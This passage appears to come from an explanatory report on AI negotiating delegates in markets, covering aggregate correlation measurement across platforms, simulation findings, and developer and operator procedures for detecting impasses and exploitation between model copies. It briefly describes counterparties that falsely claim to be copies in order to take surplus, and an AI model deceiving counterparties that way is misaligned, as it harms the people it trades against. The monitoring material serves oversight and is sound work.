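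An operator can't measure the lost surplus the way Liang and Xu did, because it doesn't know the principals' limits. But it can add test delegates with known limits to the market.

Kohli describes how several platforms could measure whether agents are moving together without revealing any client's trades. Each platform first rescales every client's daily figure so that it averages zero with a variance of one. The platforms then add up the figures and report only the total. If the daily total for *N* clients is *S*, the average correlation ρ between two clients follows from

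average of *S*² = *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ

With 10,000 clients and an average *S*² of 30 million, the correlation is about 0.30. After 100 days, the estimate of the equivalent number of independent clients has a typical error of about 14%. In bargaining, this measure would show that delegates had changed together, as they might after an update. It would miss a constant bias because the rescaling removes it, so the operator also has to monitor average prices.

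The platforms can add random noise to the totals to protect clients' privacy. In Kohli's simulations, with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise changed the estimate by about 0.2%. But it set off an automatic trading cap on many more days than necessary, so noisy totals are safer for measuring than for intervening automatically.

Counting providers cannot replace monitoring outcomes. In 240 simulated markets, the concentration of providers explained none of the variation in later severe falls, while a measure based on agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%.

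### A procedure for developers

1. Test the model against scripts, and check whether its market share is above the threshold at which softness serves its users better.
2. Put the reservation-price check outside the model, and let the delegate make a counteroffer when the check blocks a deal.
3. If copies reach impasses with each other, add a random rule for who gives way, and apply it only when the provider can verify both delegates. If outliers exploit the copies, vary the tactics and train the model not to concede to pressure alone.
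4. Try the new version in a closed segment and against scripted bluffers, then release it in stages.

If the rule for giving way is failing, the deal rate between copies will fall as the new version spreads. If the model is failing to tell copies from other agents, counterparties that claim to be copies will take more than half of the surplus on average. In either case, the developer should go back to the previous version.

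### A procedure for market operators

1. Record whether each negotiation closed, how long it took, the price, and the model on each side where the parties will disclose it.
2. Compare the deal rate for copies with that for other pairs, and use test delegates with known limits to see who gets the surplus.
3. Choose a change that fits the problem. For impasse, offer mediation with a high fee. For exploitation, use batch auctions. If delegates crowd around one partner, show how much capacity each partner has left.
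4. Introduce the change in some segments and keep similar ones unchanged for comparison.

| Change | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| **Mediation** | A growing share of negotiations goes to the mediator |
| **Batch auctions** | Test delegates with a worthwhile deal fail to trade more often |
| **Showing capacity** | Requests still pile up on one partner at the start of each day |
| **Mixing vendors** | Deal rates or prices shift in the same direction across vendors at the same time |
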